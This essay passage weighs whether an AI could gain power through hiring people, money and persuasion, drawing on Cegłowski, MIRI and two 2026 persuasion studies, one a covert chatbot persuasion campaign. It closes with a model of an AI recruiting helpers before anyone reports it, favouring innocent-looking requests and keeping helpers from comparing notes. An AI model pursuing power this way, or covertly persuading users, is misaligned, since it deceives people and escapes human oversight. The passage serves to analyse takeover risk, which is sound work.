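Maciej Cegłowski's example of Stephen Hawking and the unwilling cat raises a more basic difficulty. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that the example is unfair because Hawking was almost completely paralysed. He replies that an AI would also begin without a body, on a server, and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He adds that a very intelligent AI might be no better at thinking like a human than people are at thinking like cats.

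MIRI argues that an internet connection is enough to act in the modern economy. Software can trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls and hire staff. If an AI needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to do it. MIRI also argues that people are easier to influence than cats, because they cooperate widely and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. For example, people can respond to an offer of $50 tomorrow, which means nothing to a cat.

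The reply succeeds against the cat example, because Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, and he directed a good deal of work this way. Cegłowski's doubt about whether an AI would think like a human is also less convincing for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, than for a mind that had never encountered any.

But hiring people gives an employer only limited control over them, and that control depends on banks to move the money and courts to enforce the contracts. Grace notes that people may refuse to let AI systems own property, earn wages or vote. An AI could evade such rules with stolen money or a human partner, but banks could freeze its accounts and the partner could change their mind. Hawking's assistants could also have refused to do something they thought was wrong.

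### How persuasive AI has become

An AI without money or legal rights could still try persuasion, and there is good experimental evidence on how well AI persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

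The humans had strong incentives to do well. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

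Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

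The AI's advantage may therefore have come mainly from speed and the volume of information, and less from deeper insight into the people it was talking to. The source may not matter much to those people.

In a separate experiment that measured behaviour, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a fundraiser from a company that had worked for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

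When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, they could no longer detect an effect on donations from either the AI or the human persuaders.

### Persuasion without an invitation

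These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for their time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 Americans took part. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally.

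The secret campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. Some participants whose chatbot had not been instructed to run the campaign had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

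The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up the topic. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret campaign had encountered it. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40 percent had still never encountered it. This doesn't fully explain the campaign's weak effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a long argument.

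Users were also slightly more likely than a control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but this would make the campaign easier to detect. Because their chatbot was restrained, the results may understate what a model trained specially for persuasion could do.

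### How far persuasion falls short of control

In these experiments, the AI only partly changed people's views, on questions where they had little to lose, and most of the effect then disappeared, whereas control has to last. Moving a person's view of a policy by 13 points out of 100 is also very different from getting an engineer to hand over a password. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but neither experiment shows that they would. A small shift could still decide a close election, which would give an AI some influence over a country without control over any particular voter.

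An AI might not need to persuade most people, because a few helpers in the right places could be enough. Its difficulty is that a few people who report it could be enough to stop it. Suppose each person it approaches helps with probability *h*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

*h* / (*h* + *r*).

If one person in 1,000 helps an AI and one in 100 reports it, the AI has a 1 in 11 chance of finding a helper before the first report. Its chance of finding five helpers before then is about one in 160,000. But if the AI offers jobs that look innocent, perhaps one person in ten accepts and only one in 1,000 reports it. It then has a 95 percent chance of finding five helpers before the first report.

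Greater intelligence could help an AI choose whom to approach and make its requests look ordinary. This is a more plausible route to power than winning everyone over, but it gets harder as the tasks get more suspicious. Someone may deliver a parcel for a stranger but refuse to switch off an alarm at a data centre. To keep control, the AI would also have to stop its helpers from comparing what they had done and going to the police.
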